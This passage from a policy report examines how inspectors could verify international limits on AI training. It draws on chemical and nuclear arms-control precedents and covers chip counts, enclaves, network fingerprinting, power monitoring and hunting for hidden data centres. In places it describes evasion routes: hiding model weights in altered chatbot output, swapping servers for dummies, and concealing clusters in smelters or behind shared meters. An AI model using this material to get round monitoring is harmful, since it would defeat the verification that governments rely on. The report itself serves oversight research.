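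Article 7 of the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol also provides for managed access, which a state may request to protect commercial secrets, meet safety or security requirements, or prevent the spread of information that would help someone build a nuclear weapon. The arrangements must still allow the agency to give credible assurance that the place holds no undeclared nuclear material or activity. As written, this is stricter than the chemical rule, which requires effort from the host but doesn't guarantee the inspectors an answer. It is also easier to satisfy, because environmental samples can reveal uranium without anyone studying the machinery.

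### What inspectors must keep to themselves

Inspectors inevitably notice things that the site has not covered. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires them to request only the data they need and to make no record of unrelated information they come across. They may not pass confidential information to unauthorised people, even after leaving the organisation. They also sign personal secrecy agreements that run for five years after their employment ends, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists. Where a plant has a facility agreement, the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality rules require it to cover how to store confidential information on site, so that an inspector can consult a sensitive document without taking it to The Hague.

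The US Senate doubted that these promises were enough, so it attached conditions to ratification (U.S. Senate, 1997). One applies if an OPCW employee wilfully leaks an American company's secrets and causes it a financial loss. The president then has 270 days to certify that the Director-General has waived the employee's legal immunity. Otherwise the United States must withhold half of its annual contribution until the OPCW grants the waiver or the injured company is satisfied. The Senate also required an independent office within the OPCW to check every year that the organisation stores secrets safely.

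### Warrants and American exceptions

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police generally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets foreign inspectors into private businesses, sometimes because of another government's accusation, which may fall well short of probable cause.

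Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, argued that the Justice Department probably could not meet the constitutional standard. American courts accept a lighter "administrative" warrant for regulatory checks, but Hersey and Ventura thought it could not cover challenge inspections. They also objected that a bill then before Congress would stop judges from blocking unconstitutional inspections, and concluded that the treaty was "constitutionally infirm".

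A law Congress passed in October 1998 sets different warrant requirements for routine and challenge inspections. According to the text on GovInfo, an owner may refuse consent "for any reason or no reason", and the government must then ask a judge for a warrant. For a routine inspection, the judge must promptly issue an administrative warrant if the government shows, among other things, that the plant is subject to inspection and that the OPCW selected it properly. For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

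This split seems sensible for routine inspections, since random selection protects a company from harassment better than a judge's opinion of the evidence would. But it could stop a challenge inspection. The OPCW doesn't judge the strength of an accusation, but an American judge would have to, and the accusing government might not want to hand over its intelligence. The Convention allows for constitutional limits on searches, so the United States would not necessarily be in breach if a warrant application failed, but it would still have to offer another way to resolve the doubt.

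Other American exceptions are harder to reconcile with the treaty. The president may deny any inspection that could threaten national security, although Article IX says members "shall permit" challenge inspections. No sample may leave the country for analysis. *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997), on GovInfo, records that President Clinton had already promised this to the Senate. A country that accused the United States of a violation would therefore have to trust laboratories on American soil. Another provision, also published on GovInfo, lets the president reject an individual inspector as a risk to national security or "economic well-being", and no court can review the decision.

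The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the purpose of these provisions as protecting national security, and reports that supporters of the Convention called some of them "treaty-breaking" and lobbied to amend them. The Senate was much more willing to have other countries inspected. One of its conditions requires the president to seek a challenge inspection urgently, but only after the president finds persuasive information that another member's violation threatens American security.

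An American law on AI inspections would raise the same questions, because private companies own most of the large data centres. Judges could probably issue administrative warrants for random visits to declared sites. The government might need probable cause from satellite images, chip sales records or a whistleblower to enter a suspected site without the owner's consent. Congress would also have to change the chemical law's rule that keeps research and personnel data out of inspections unless the Convention requires them, because much of the evidence about a training run is research data.

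### What a data centre has to hide

The owner of a data centre would mainly want to protect model weights, algorithms, customers' data and any military work. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that make up a trained model. A trillion of them, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive. A spy who copies the weights can run the model on someone else's chips, without the construction work that would still be needed after photographing a chemical reactor.

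A company's algorithms, meaning its methods for training better models for less money, may be even harder to protect. RAND, an American research organisation, points out that such knowledge is spread widely within a company and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Customers' data might include medical records or a law firm's correspondence. Military users would object to any visitor. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff, because what a state reveals to prove its compliance may make it less secure. The paper advises governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, which would at least make visits easier to accept.

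Some of the chemical measures would work in a server hall with little change.

| Measure at a chemical site | In a server hall |
|---|---|
| Remove papers from offices | Works; staff can also clean whiteboards |
| Cover equipment | Works for cooling systems and cabling, but inspectors must see enough of each rack to count its chips |
| Log off computers | Works for a hardware count, but not for checking what the chips are doing |
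| Test samples only for listed chemicals | Needs a digital equivalent that tests only for agreed violations |
| Let inspectors pick rooms at random | Works well with racks |
| Admit only individual inspectors | Works, but one person can check fewer racks and can still remember secrets |

Random selection suits a server hall better than a chemical site, because a secret chemical laboratory may need only one room, while a large training run occupies many racks. If an operator used 100 of a hall's 1,000 racks for a banned run, the sampling rule that nuclear inspectors use shows that checking 23 racks would give a 90% chance of including at least one of those 100. With 32 H100s in each rack, the 100 racks would still take about two and a half years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

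An operator can move software faster than laboratory equipment. If the operator learned which racks the inspectors had chosen, it could shift the banned work elsewhere before they got there. The inspectors would therefore need records that the operator had submitted before the racks were chosen and could not later change, like the daily reports that nuclear fuel factories send to an electronic mailbox.

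Logging off computers fails in a data centre for a more basic reason, which is that inspectors have to check the computation itself. Chemical inspectors lose little when computers are logged off, because their evidence is the chemicals in the tanks.

### Counting hardware without reading data

The simplest substitute is to count the chips without examining the data. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could do this immediately, and install cameras to check that no chips leave. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Ansari rated the technical readiness of 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce AI rules, and considered physical inspection the only one of the six verification methods that was deployable at the time. It is also the most popular method, with on-site inspectors appearing in seven of the eight proposals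 compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) and tamper-proof cameras in five.

Counting chips reveals how much computing capacity a company has and something about how it arranges its data halls, but not model weights or customer data. A count can expose missing or extra chips, but not a banned use of declared chips.

### Equipment that both sides can trust

To learn more, inspectors would need equipment that observes the computation without passing on its contents. One option is to build the monitor into the AI chip. Ansari cites an estimate that this would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. The chips would also be hard to trust. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so neither China nor the United States could be sure that a monitoring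 chip made by the other did only what its makers promised.

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about separate devices attached to the network. These could use older, simpler components that the two sides make or test together, and might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) describes a design that doesn't need a processor both sides trust. A device on every cable between a data centre's computers and the outside world would turn the passing data into hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data change but don't reveal what the data are. Only the hashes would go to the inspectors. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light, would give the operator an identical copy of what is sent, so the operator could check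 that nothing else is leaving. The inspectors could later pick a hash and require the operator to produce the matching data inside a secure facility.

Nobody has yet tested the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They also describe how an operator could exploit the privacy to smuggle out data by slightly altering the wording of ordinary chatbot answers. In the worst case, an operator with 200,000 chips could send out 40 megabits a second this way, enough to transfer a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the computations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this smuggling, because inspectors could then detect any altered answer by rerunning the calculation.

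### Checks that return only a verdict

Just as inspectors can test a sample only for listed chemicals, a computer can examine secret data and release only the result. Some AI chips already have a version of this, called a secure enclave. The enclave encrypts its memory so that the owner of the building can't read it, and produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Two parties who distrust each other can both check the fingerprint, send in their secrets and receive only the output they agreed on.

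In *Double Blind Evals* (November 2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues reported the first such test of a company's proprietary model against another organisation's secret questions. They put Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and unpublished safety prompts into an enclave on an H100 GPU. Google didn't see the prompts, and the evaluators didn't receive the model's weights. Staff at the research institute AVERI still had to read some of the model's answers to judge them.

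The pilot is encouraging for audits between cooperating companies, but rival states would need much more. It used a single chip. Some of Google's code was too hard to convert into a form that the other side could inspect, but AVERI accepted the arrangement anyway. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud and helped to verify the enclave. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this requires more trust in the company, and that the enclave's guarantees fail if the cloud provider and the chip maker collude.

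Enclaves are also weak against physical tampering. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), their designers concentrate on software attacks and have largely given up physical resistance in exchange for speed. That is reasonable when a customer trusts a cloud company to guard the building, but during an inspection the operator who guards the building is also the suspect, and therefore the person most likely to attack the enclave.

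Commercial use of secure enclaves is also limited. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* found that Google sold them to cloud customers but did not offer them for ordinary use of Gemini, and that Anthropic and OpenAI documented no equivalent. It estimated that companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator required them to run models in enclaves. Ansari says that enclaves strong enough for governance still need research and development, as does cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model.

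A sealed room could offer better physical protection. *If you can't trust then verify* describes one inside the data centre, where each side has its own computer and only a signed verdict comes out. Harack and colleagues would instead use a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. Both ideas are at an early stage. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about data centre computations, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

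Limiting inspectors to yes-or-no answers protects a model's weights very well. If inspectors received 10,000 verdicts a day for ten years, and each leaked one bit, they would collect about 4.6 megabytes. A one-terabyte model is more than 200,000 times larger. The limit protects algorithms less well, because a single answer to "Does this run use method X?" could be worth a great deal to a competitor. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions as carefully as on the equipment.

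AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes allowing far more exposure, with human auditors sent into AI companies and given a broad view of their work. This needs less new technology, but rival auditors would hear the conversations and see the screens through which RAND expects algorithms to leak.

### Espionage and sabotage

Even a machine that judged compliance perfectly would need people to install and check it. The fear that inspectors might be spies has a precedent. In the 1990s, US intelligence agencies used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. A paper from the Italian institute IAI warns that using inspection rights for other purposes can eventually destroy the confidence an agreement depends on.

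Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* covers 99 verification arrangements in 31 agreements. In 58 of the 61 arrangements between two states, the parties inspected each other. Agreements with more members more often used an international body, whose inspectors had access to wider areas. An American–Chinese treaty on AI would therefore tend to use inspectors from the other party, the type that hosts trust least, unless the two governments chose otherwise.

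Sabotage is a greater worry in a data centre than in most chemical plants because so much depends on a few connections. War on the Rocks (2025) cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that describes attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre. An inspector who has learned the layout of the power and cooling systems would know where to aim such an attack. Some monitoring equipment could also disrupt the site. An optical splitter can't alter the signal it copies, but the device that Cankaya and colleagues propose also rewrites parts of the traffic to block hidden messages, so a fault in it could cut the data centre off. Inspectors could reduce this risk, but not remove it, by bringing several identical devices and letting the host choose some to take apart.

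Military sites would be the hardest to open to inspectors. Iran already argues that inspectors' findings could guide air strikes, and armed forces could make the same argument about a data centre used to plan operations. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could check before the owner moved them to a secret location. Exempting military computing would be easier politically, but a state could then carry out its banned training run in a military data centre.

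## Routine inspection of declared data centres

Researchers have worked out much of a routine inspection regime for data centres on paper, borrowing most of its steps from chemical and nuclear arms control. Checking what a computer has been calculating is the step with no real precedent.

### The proposals and their rules

Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification includes a worked example for AI. In the example, states promise to report where all their advanced AI chips are, and to keep those of data-centre quality in declared places such as factories, warehouses and data centres. They also promise that every chip will have certain hardware features, including a unique identifier. Inspectors look for large numbers of missing or tampered-with chips. Baker offers the scheme to show that nuclear methods could be adapted, and does not recommend it as policy.

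Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider rules that restrict training runs, for example by setting a maximum number of FLOP or requiring a licence, and rules that restrict the size, number or location of data centres. Of the ten methods they describe, on-site inspection works best for the rules on data centres. They think inspectors probably could not detect a banned training run unless the chips also logged their activity.

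The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues covers a wider range of agreements, from sharing knowledge about AI risks to regulating what data centres compute. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions. For example, they assumed that developers could train a large model across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so their scheme has to cover small sites too.

The most detailed text is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than people until researchers can make it safe. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs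 are unrestricted. Further training of existing models is limited to 10²³ FLOP.

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the draft would have banned it. Scher and colleagues chose the limit because they expect models below it to be safe, at least with the algorithms of 2025. A low limit also makes inspection harder, because a violator needs fewer chips to exceed it.

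Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. Some groundwork is under way between the United States and China, whose inspectors the treaty relies on. In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published Shih, Song and colleagues' *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, in which American, Chinese and other researchers examine how far the two countries can check each other's AI commitments.

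### The register and the first inventory

The draft treaty gives each state 120 days to register every cluster of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would count. Since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, few hobbyists would exceed this threshold by accident. The register lists the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips, and how they are connected. The state updates it at least every 90 days, which is more often than the yearly reports on chemical plants but less often than the monthly reports on nuclear material.

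Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger data centre and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. The draft also suggests inspectors should be able to reach every site from an international airport within 12 hours, the same time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for getting a team to a Schedule 2 plant.

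Inspectors would then check the first register, as the IAEA checked North Korea's opening declaration in 1992. According to Baker, they could compare the building with its drawings to rule out secret rooms, count the chips in the server halls, and look for chips in rooms that supposedly have none. Colleagues would watch the exits so that nobody could remove servers from a room before the inspectors reached it.

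Scher and colleagues suggest that states could spread out the work by starting with data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, then taking 30 days for those above 10,000. But this would give owners of smaller clusters longer to hide them.

### Serial numbers and seals

Inspectors would pick serial numbers at random from the register and ask the operator to produce those chips. In nuclear inspections, the same drums of uranium could be counted twice if they were trucked from one factory to another between visits. Unique serial numbers prevent this with chips, because a chip registered at one site can't also be registered at another. An operator could still claim that a missing chip had been shipped out the day before, so Baker suggests requiring sites to keep each chip for a minimum period before shipping it on.

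Stickers are easy to copy, however. In 2026 American prosecutors indicted three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged plot to smuggle AI chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the men allegedly replaced servers that had already been shipped with non-working dummies bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection.

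Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors verify the credentials of the staff they meet, check the labels for signs of tampering, and make sure the equipment works. A stronger test is to verify a chip's identity while it is switched on, using a secret cryptographic key stored inside it. Their advice is for officials enforcing American export rules, but they expect the same methods to be useful for international agreements.

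Two of their other ideas would reduce inspectors' travel. An inspectorate could ask for randomly chosen chips to be delivered to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. It could also have computers at known locations send a chip a message and time its reply, which gives the chip's maximum distance from each computer. Engineers have built a rough prototype of the second method for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the network. That is cheap compared with the OPCW's annual budget of €83 million. But an operator could distort the timing by rerouting traffic, and the method can't locate a chip that is switched off or still in its box.

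Seals would work less well in a server hall than in a plutonium store, because chips need repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of an American supercomputing centre that replaced about 0.45% of its AI chips each year. At that rate, technicians at a site with 100,000 chips would open servers about 450 times a year just to replace chips, and someone would have to supervise or film each repair. Seals would be more useful on spare chips in storage, or on machines that the agreement requires to stay off.

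### Moving, making and destroying chips

Under the draft treaty, a state must give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. The inspectorate has to approve the move and may watch it. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify that the operator has destroyed it. This follows the practice at chemical weapons destruction plants.

New chips would enter the register at the factory. The model is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union each kept inspectors permanently at the gates of a missile plant in the other country. The treaty allowed this for 13 years. The inspectors could weigh any departing vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases X-ray it, but they could not go inside the plant.

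Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for monitoring chip factories and the perimeters of data centres. The precedent is imperfect because a missile stage has to leave by lorry or rail, whereas a person can carry an AI chip in a rucksack, so inspectors would have to search people and bags as well as vehicles. A chip's capabilities are also harder to judge from the outside than a missile stage's, although AI chips have far more fast memory than phone chips. Inspectors would, however, have few chip factories to watch, since TSMC makes most of the advanced chips.

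### Continuous monitoring

The draft treaty also requires states to accept continuous checks at every registered cluster. These could involve resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, or instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic. The nearest parallel in chemical arms control is again the destruction plant, where inspectors were always present. Scher and colleagues also point to American nuclear power stations, each of which has two resident inspectors from the national safety regulator. If inspectors can't establish what a data centre's chips are doing, the draft treaty requires the operator to switch the chips off.

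Calculating how much an occasional visit would catch makes the case for such close monitoring clearer. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers of eight chips each, and the operator has secretly removed whole servers. The sampling rule that nuclear inspectors use gives the number of servers to check for a 90% chance of finding at least one missing.

| Chips missing | Servers missing | Servers to check | Time for the missing chips to perform 10²⁴ FLOP |
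|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,250 | about 23 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 125 | about 230 | 12 days |
| 80 | 10 | about 2,570 | 5 months |
| 16 | 2 | about 8,550 | 2 years |

The last column assumes, as the draft does, that the chips calculate in a fast, low-precision number format at half their peak speed. If they used the H100's more common 16-bit format at 40% of peak speed, each run would take about two and a half times as long.

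If a pair of inspectors needed ten minutes for each server, they would take about five working days to check the 230 servers needed to detect the loss of 1,000 chips, and about eight months to check the 8,550 needed to detect the loss of 16. A single visit could therefore detect the larger loss fairly easily, but not the smaller one. If the operator took one chip from each of 1,000 servers rather than whole servers, inspectors would need to check only 29 servers, provided they checked all eight chips in each. An operator trying to avoid detection would therefore take whole servers and replace them with dummies.

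Frequency is the bigger problem. To catch 1,000 missing chips before they finish a banned run, inspectors would have to repeat the check every 12 days, or about 7,000 server checks a year at one data centre. By comparison, the IAEA verified about 24,000 seals worldwide in 2025. Inspectors would therefore have to rely mostly on cameras and electronic identity checks between visits. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the same chips would need more than three years to reach it, so an annual count would be enough.

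### Why a complete count is not enough

Even a perfect inventory would not show how the chips had been used. If the operator removed nothing and inspectors found all 100,000 chips in place, the operator could still have used them together to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours, on a night when demand was low, and returned them to serving customers by morning.

Civilian nuclear plants are also dual-use, since centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But making weapons-grade uranium requires rearranging the equipment, and it leaves telltale particles. An operator can switch a data centre to a prohibited use by changing only the software, and Baker finds no obvious equivalent of those particles. Cankaya and colleagues likewise consider computing power much more dual-use than nuclear material. Nuclear verification therefore offers little guidance on how to tell permitted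 from prohibited uses of a data centre.

One response is to restrict the hardware so that it can do only the permitted work. Training requires chips to exchange far more data with one another than answering questions does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. Operators could do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

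However, a group of 128 H100s could still perform 10²⁴ FLOP on its own in about three months. The approach works better with a higher limit, because one group would need about 25 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. The approach would also become less effective if developers found ways to train models over slower connections, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects them to do.

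Limits on training also don't control how people use existing models. Scher and colleagues note that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is being used for dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. In August 2025 they judged that existing models probably could not contribute much to such research. AI agents have since taken on a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so this gap matters more now.

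### Accounting for computation

To check how an operator uses declared chips, inspectors could keep accounts of computation much as the IAEA keeps accounts of plutonium. The operator declares each job, including the code, the data, and the chips and hours it used. Inspectors verify a sample of jobs and compare the total with what the site could have done:

unexplained chip-hours = chip-hours available − chip-hours of verified work

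In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. If 1% of those remain unexplained, the gap is 720,000 chip-hours, enough for about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the assumptions above. That is more than twice the draft treaty's limit. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, an operator would have to accumulate unexplained chip-hours at this rate for more than three years to reach it. Inspectors have the same difficulty with plutonium at large reprocessing plants, where a small unexplained percentage can be a significant amount.

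Inspectors also need to know how many hours the chips spent idle, because an operator could otherwise report a secret training run as idle time. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe several ways to check such reports. They expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

### Recording network traffic

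Cankaya and colleagues propose a fingerprinting device that would let inspectors check random samples of a data centre's outside traffic against the declared work. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how much traffic there is. With 3,200 random checks, inspectors have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record if the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, but only a 0.3% chance if it has misreported one in a million.

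The device, still untested, would cover only the data centre's connections to the outside world, so it couldn't directly detect a secret training run inside, although it could make the finished model hard to get out. Inspectors could observe the computation itself with further taps on the cables between chips. Proving from that internal traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job is an unsolved research problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

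### Re-running samples of declared work

Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights during training, called checkpoints. Inspectors could pick a stretch of training between two checkpoints and repeat it on a computer that both sides trust, starting from the first checkpoint and using the declared code and data. They would then compare the result with the second checkpoint. If 1% of the stretches were falsely declared, checking 230 at random would give inspectors a 90% chance of finding at least one.

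The same calculation can give slightly different results on AI chips, because the chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors would have to accept small differences, which a cheat could exploit, or require operators to make their calculations exactly repeatable. A developer might also design code and data to pass the test. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop ways of detecting this.

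Re-running declared work would also require a trusted computer, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". Even then, re-running would confirm only that the declared work was genuine. To find undeclared work, inspectors would also need an independent estimate of the total computation the chips had done.

### Measuring power

Power meters could supply that estimate. They could also help identify the type of work, because training tends to draw a high, steady current for a long time. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using measurements such as power and network use. That result was obtained under cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the method on operators trying to disguise their work. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of permitted jobs, a data centre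 that ran 1,000 such jobs a day would set off 50 false alarms. As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no study that had measured the false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) addresses disguised work more directly. The experiment measured the current supplied to an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, during training, inference and work unrelated to AI. In some cases, the training was hidden inside declared inference. This is a more realistic test than using software to classify undisguised jobs, but one chip on a test bench is far simpler than a hall where thousands of chips share a power supply.

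### Reports from the chips themselves

The most direct method is for each chip to report what it has done. The H100 already counts its operations and memory accesses, but Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against cheating. Nvidia designed them to help programmers find faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's built-in software.

Ansari describes two stronger designs. One would spread up to 10,000 tiny security circuits across the chip, taking up less than 1% of its area. Each circuit would stop the chip once the chip had used up a licensed amount of computing. The other would enclose the AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checked everything going in and out. Ansari cites a finding that no working prototypes of such on-chip mechanisms exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more optimistic about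 the second design and estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

No hardware design will withstand every attack by a government with its own chip laboratories. Ansari argues that the hardware need only reveal tampering, as an IAEA seal does. That seems a sensible standard, provided inspectors visit often enough to notice the tampering before a banned run ends.

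### What inspections might cost

Baker made rough estimates of the direct cost of inspecting AI chips and compared them with the cost of nuclear inspections.

| | IAEA safeguards | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | About 2,900 inspections a year | 100 to 1,000 large data centres to inspect, plus a small number of chip factories |
| Items checked each year | About 165,000, including 25,000 seals | 58,000 to 580,000 chips |
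| World economic output lost to interruptions | 0.002% | 0.006% |

An inspectorate that made 2,900 inspections a year could visit each of 1,000 data centres almost three times. Baker concludes that inspecting chips would cost less than nuclear inspection or roughly the same, where "roughly the same" means less than ten times as much. Some of Baker's assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. The figure for checks assumes 2.5 billion relevant chips, far more than existed in 2023, and the figure for lost output assumes that AI chips produce all of the world's economic output.

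Another assumption makes the estimate too low for the draft treaty. Baker supposes that a serious violation takes at least 10,000 chips running for a year. For a 90% chance of detection, the number of checks needed is roughly:

2.3 × total number of chips ÷ number of chips in the violation

If a violation takes only 1,000 chips, inspectors have to check ten times as many chips at each visit. If those chips can finish in 12 days instead of a year, inspectors also have to visit about 30 times as often, which brings the total to about 300 times as many checks. Baker's comparison therefore supports inspections under a limit that takes tens of thousands of chips running for months to break. It doesn't show that visits could enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP at a similar cost.

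The estimate also leaves out the cost of developing monitoring equipment and building it into chips or data centres, and any loss of computing speed the equipment causes. Baker thought research and a narrow set of rules could in theory keep these costs manageable. But in 2023 Baker also expected states to pay less for AI verification than for nuclear verification, because they gave AI security a lower priority.

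## Challenge inspection of suspected data centres

Routine inspectors could account for every chip in every declared data centre and still miss a secret data centre, so some proposals add a right to inspect undeclared sites. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes challenge inspections, modelled on the OPCW's, for sites that may be exceeding limits on computing. Its claim that the chemical system makes secret weapons programmes hard to sustain is too generous, since Syria hid part of its programme for 11 years and no state requested a challenge inspection. Scher and colleagues set out a more detailed version in Article X of their draft treaty, which a government could use only if it already suspected a particular building.

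### What could raise suspicion

Large data centres are easy to notice from above because they need electrical substations and a lot of cooling. Infrared images can also show whether one is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a working data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images with a resolution of 3.5 metres, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that these images reveal when a site starts operating. But analysts are unlikely to be able to distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one in satellite images, and may mistake either for another kind of industrial building.

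The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared satellite images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, Tennessee, with company announcements. At both sites, the images contradicted some of what the companies had announced. Both sites were publicly known, so the study is only weak evidence about how well satellite imagery can find a data centre that its owner is trying to hide.

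The research organisation Epoch AI looks for data centres using satellite images and building permits. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, by November 2025 Epoch AI had found sites with about 15% of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. It concentrated on the largest sites, and intelligence agencies could presumably find more.

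Sales records cover far more of the world's chips. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. According to the paper, investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That gives a rough but very high upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China alone. Knowing who bought a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in.

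Data centres also need specialised equipment other than chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest examining the records of those suppliers too. Electricians, cooling engineers and delivery drivers may also notice something odd. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful to international inspectors for clusters of every size from 16 to 100,000 chips, but expect satellites to be of no use for clusters of 100. Their draft would cancel any contract that stops someone reporting a violation, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, though a technician in a police state would first have to get out of the country.

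### How small a site could escape notice

*How to Catch a GPU* describes how smaller data centres have fewer distinctive features. The last column of the table below gives Scher and colleagues' estimates of how hard data centres of each size are to find.

| H100-equivalents | What is visible from outside | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large site with major power lines | Easy |
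| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, often on a fairly small building | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Unclear |
| 100 | Possibly just a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | May be quite hard below this size |

Cooling is much of the reason a site with 10,000 H100s is easier to detect than one with 1,000. The larger site draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and can fit into 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them on such a small building would stand out. When a researcher tested image-recognition software on known data centres, it identified all those above 10 MW and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish a firm limit, but the result is consistent with larger sites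 needing more visible cooling equipment.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, *How to Catch a GPU* says that investigators could not completely rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. For example, a government could put the chips inside an aluminium smelter, where people already expect thick power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter.

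### Searching the power grid

A developer could also avoid building a large site by using distributed training, in which many small clusters each train their own copy of a model and periodically exchange updates. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether American electricity records could expose such clusters, including ones as small as the 16 H100s that the draft treaty lets people keep unregistered.

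Sixteen H100s with their cooling use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. That would be obvious on a household's meter, but about 943,000 American commercial buildings use at least as much. Most of those buildings use far less at night, however, while a training cluster runs around the clock. Parshall concludes that investigators could almost always identify a cluster that has its own meter.

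Utilities have already found loads of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at sites that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kW each. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power that customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. This comparison would not reveal a cluster whose owner pays for its electricity, because the meter would record all the power it used.

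A cluster is harder to find when it shares a meter with a factory or office block that uses at least five times as much power. Parshall estimates that 235,000 American sites could each hide 16 chips this way. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP within two years would take about 130 such clusters. If inspectors chose sites at random and never overlooked a cluster they visited, they would need about 2,650 visits a year for a 95% chance of finding at least one, or about 6,700 in Parshall's worst case. American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year, so either number is feasible for a national agency.

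Smaller runs are much harder to find. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 13 clusters, and finding one would take about 24,000 visits a year. One or two clusters could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. By the same method, inspectors would need roughly 90,000 to 110,000 visits a year at that limit.

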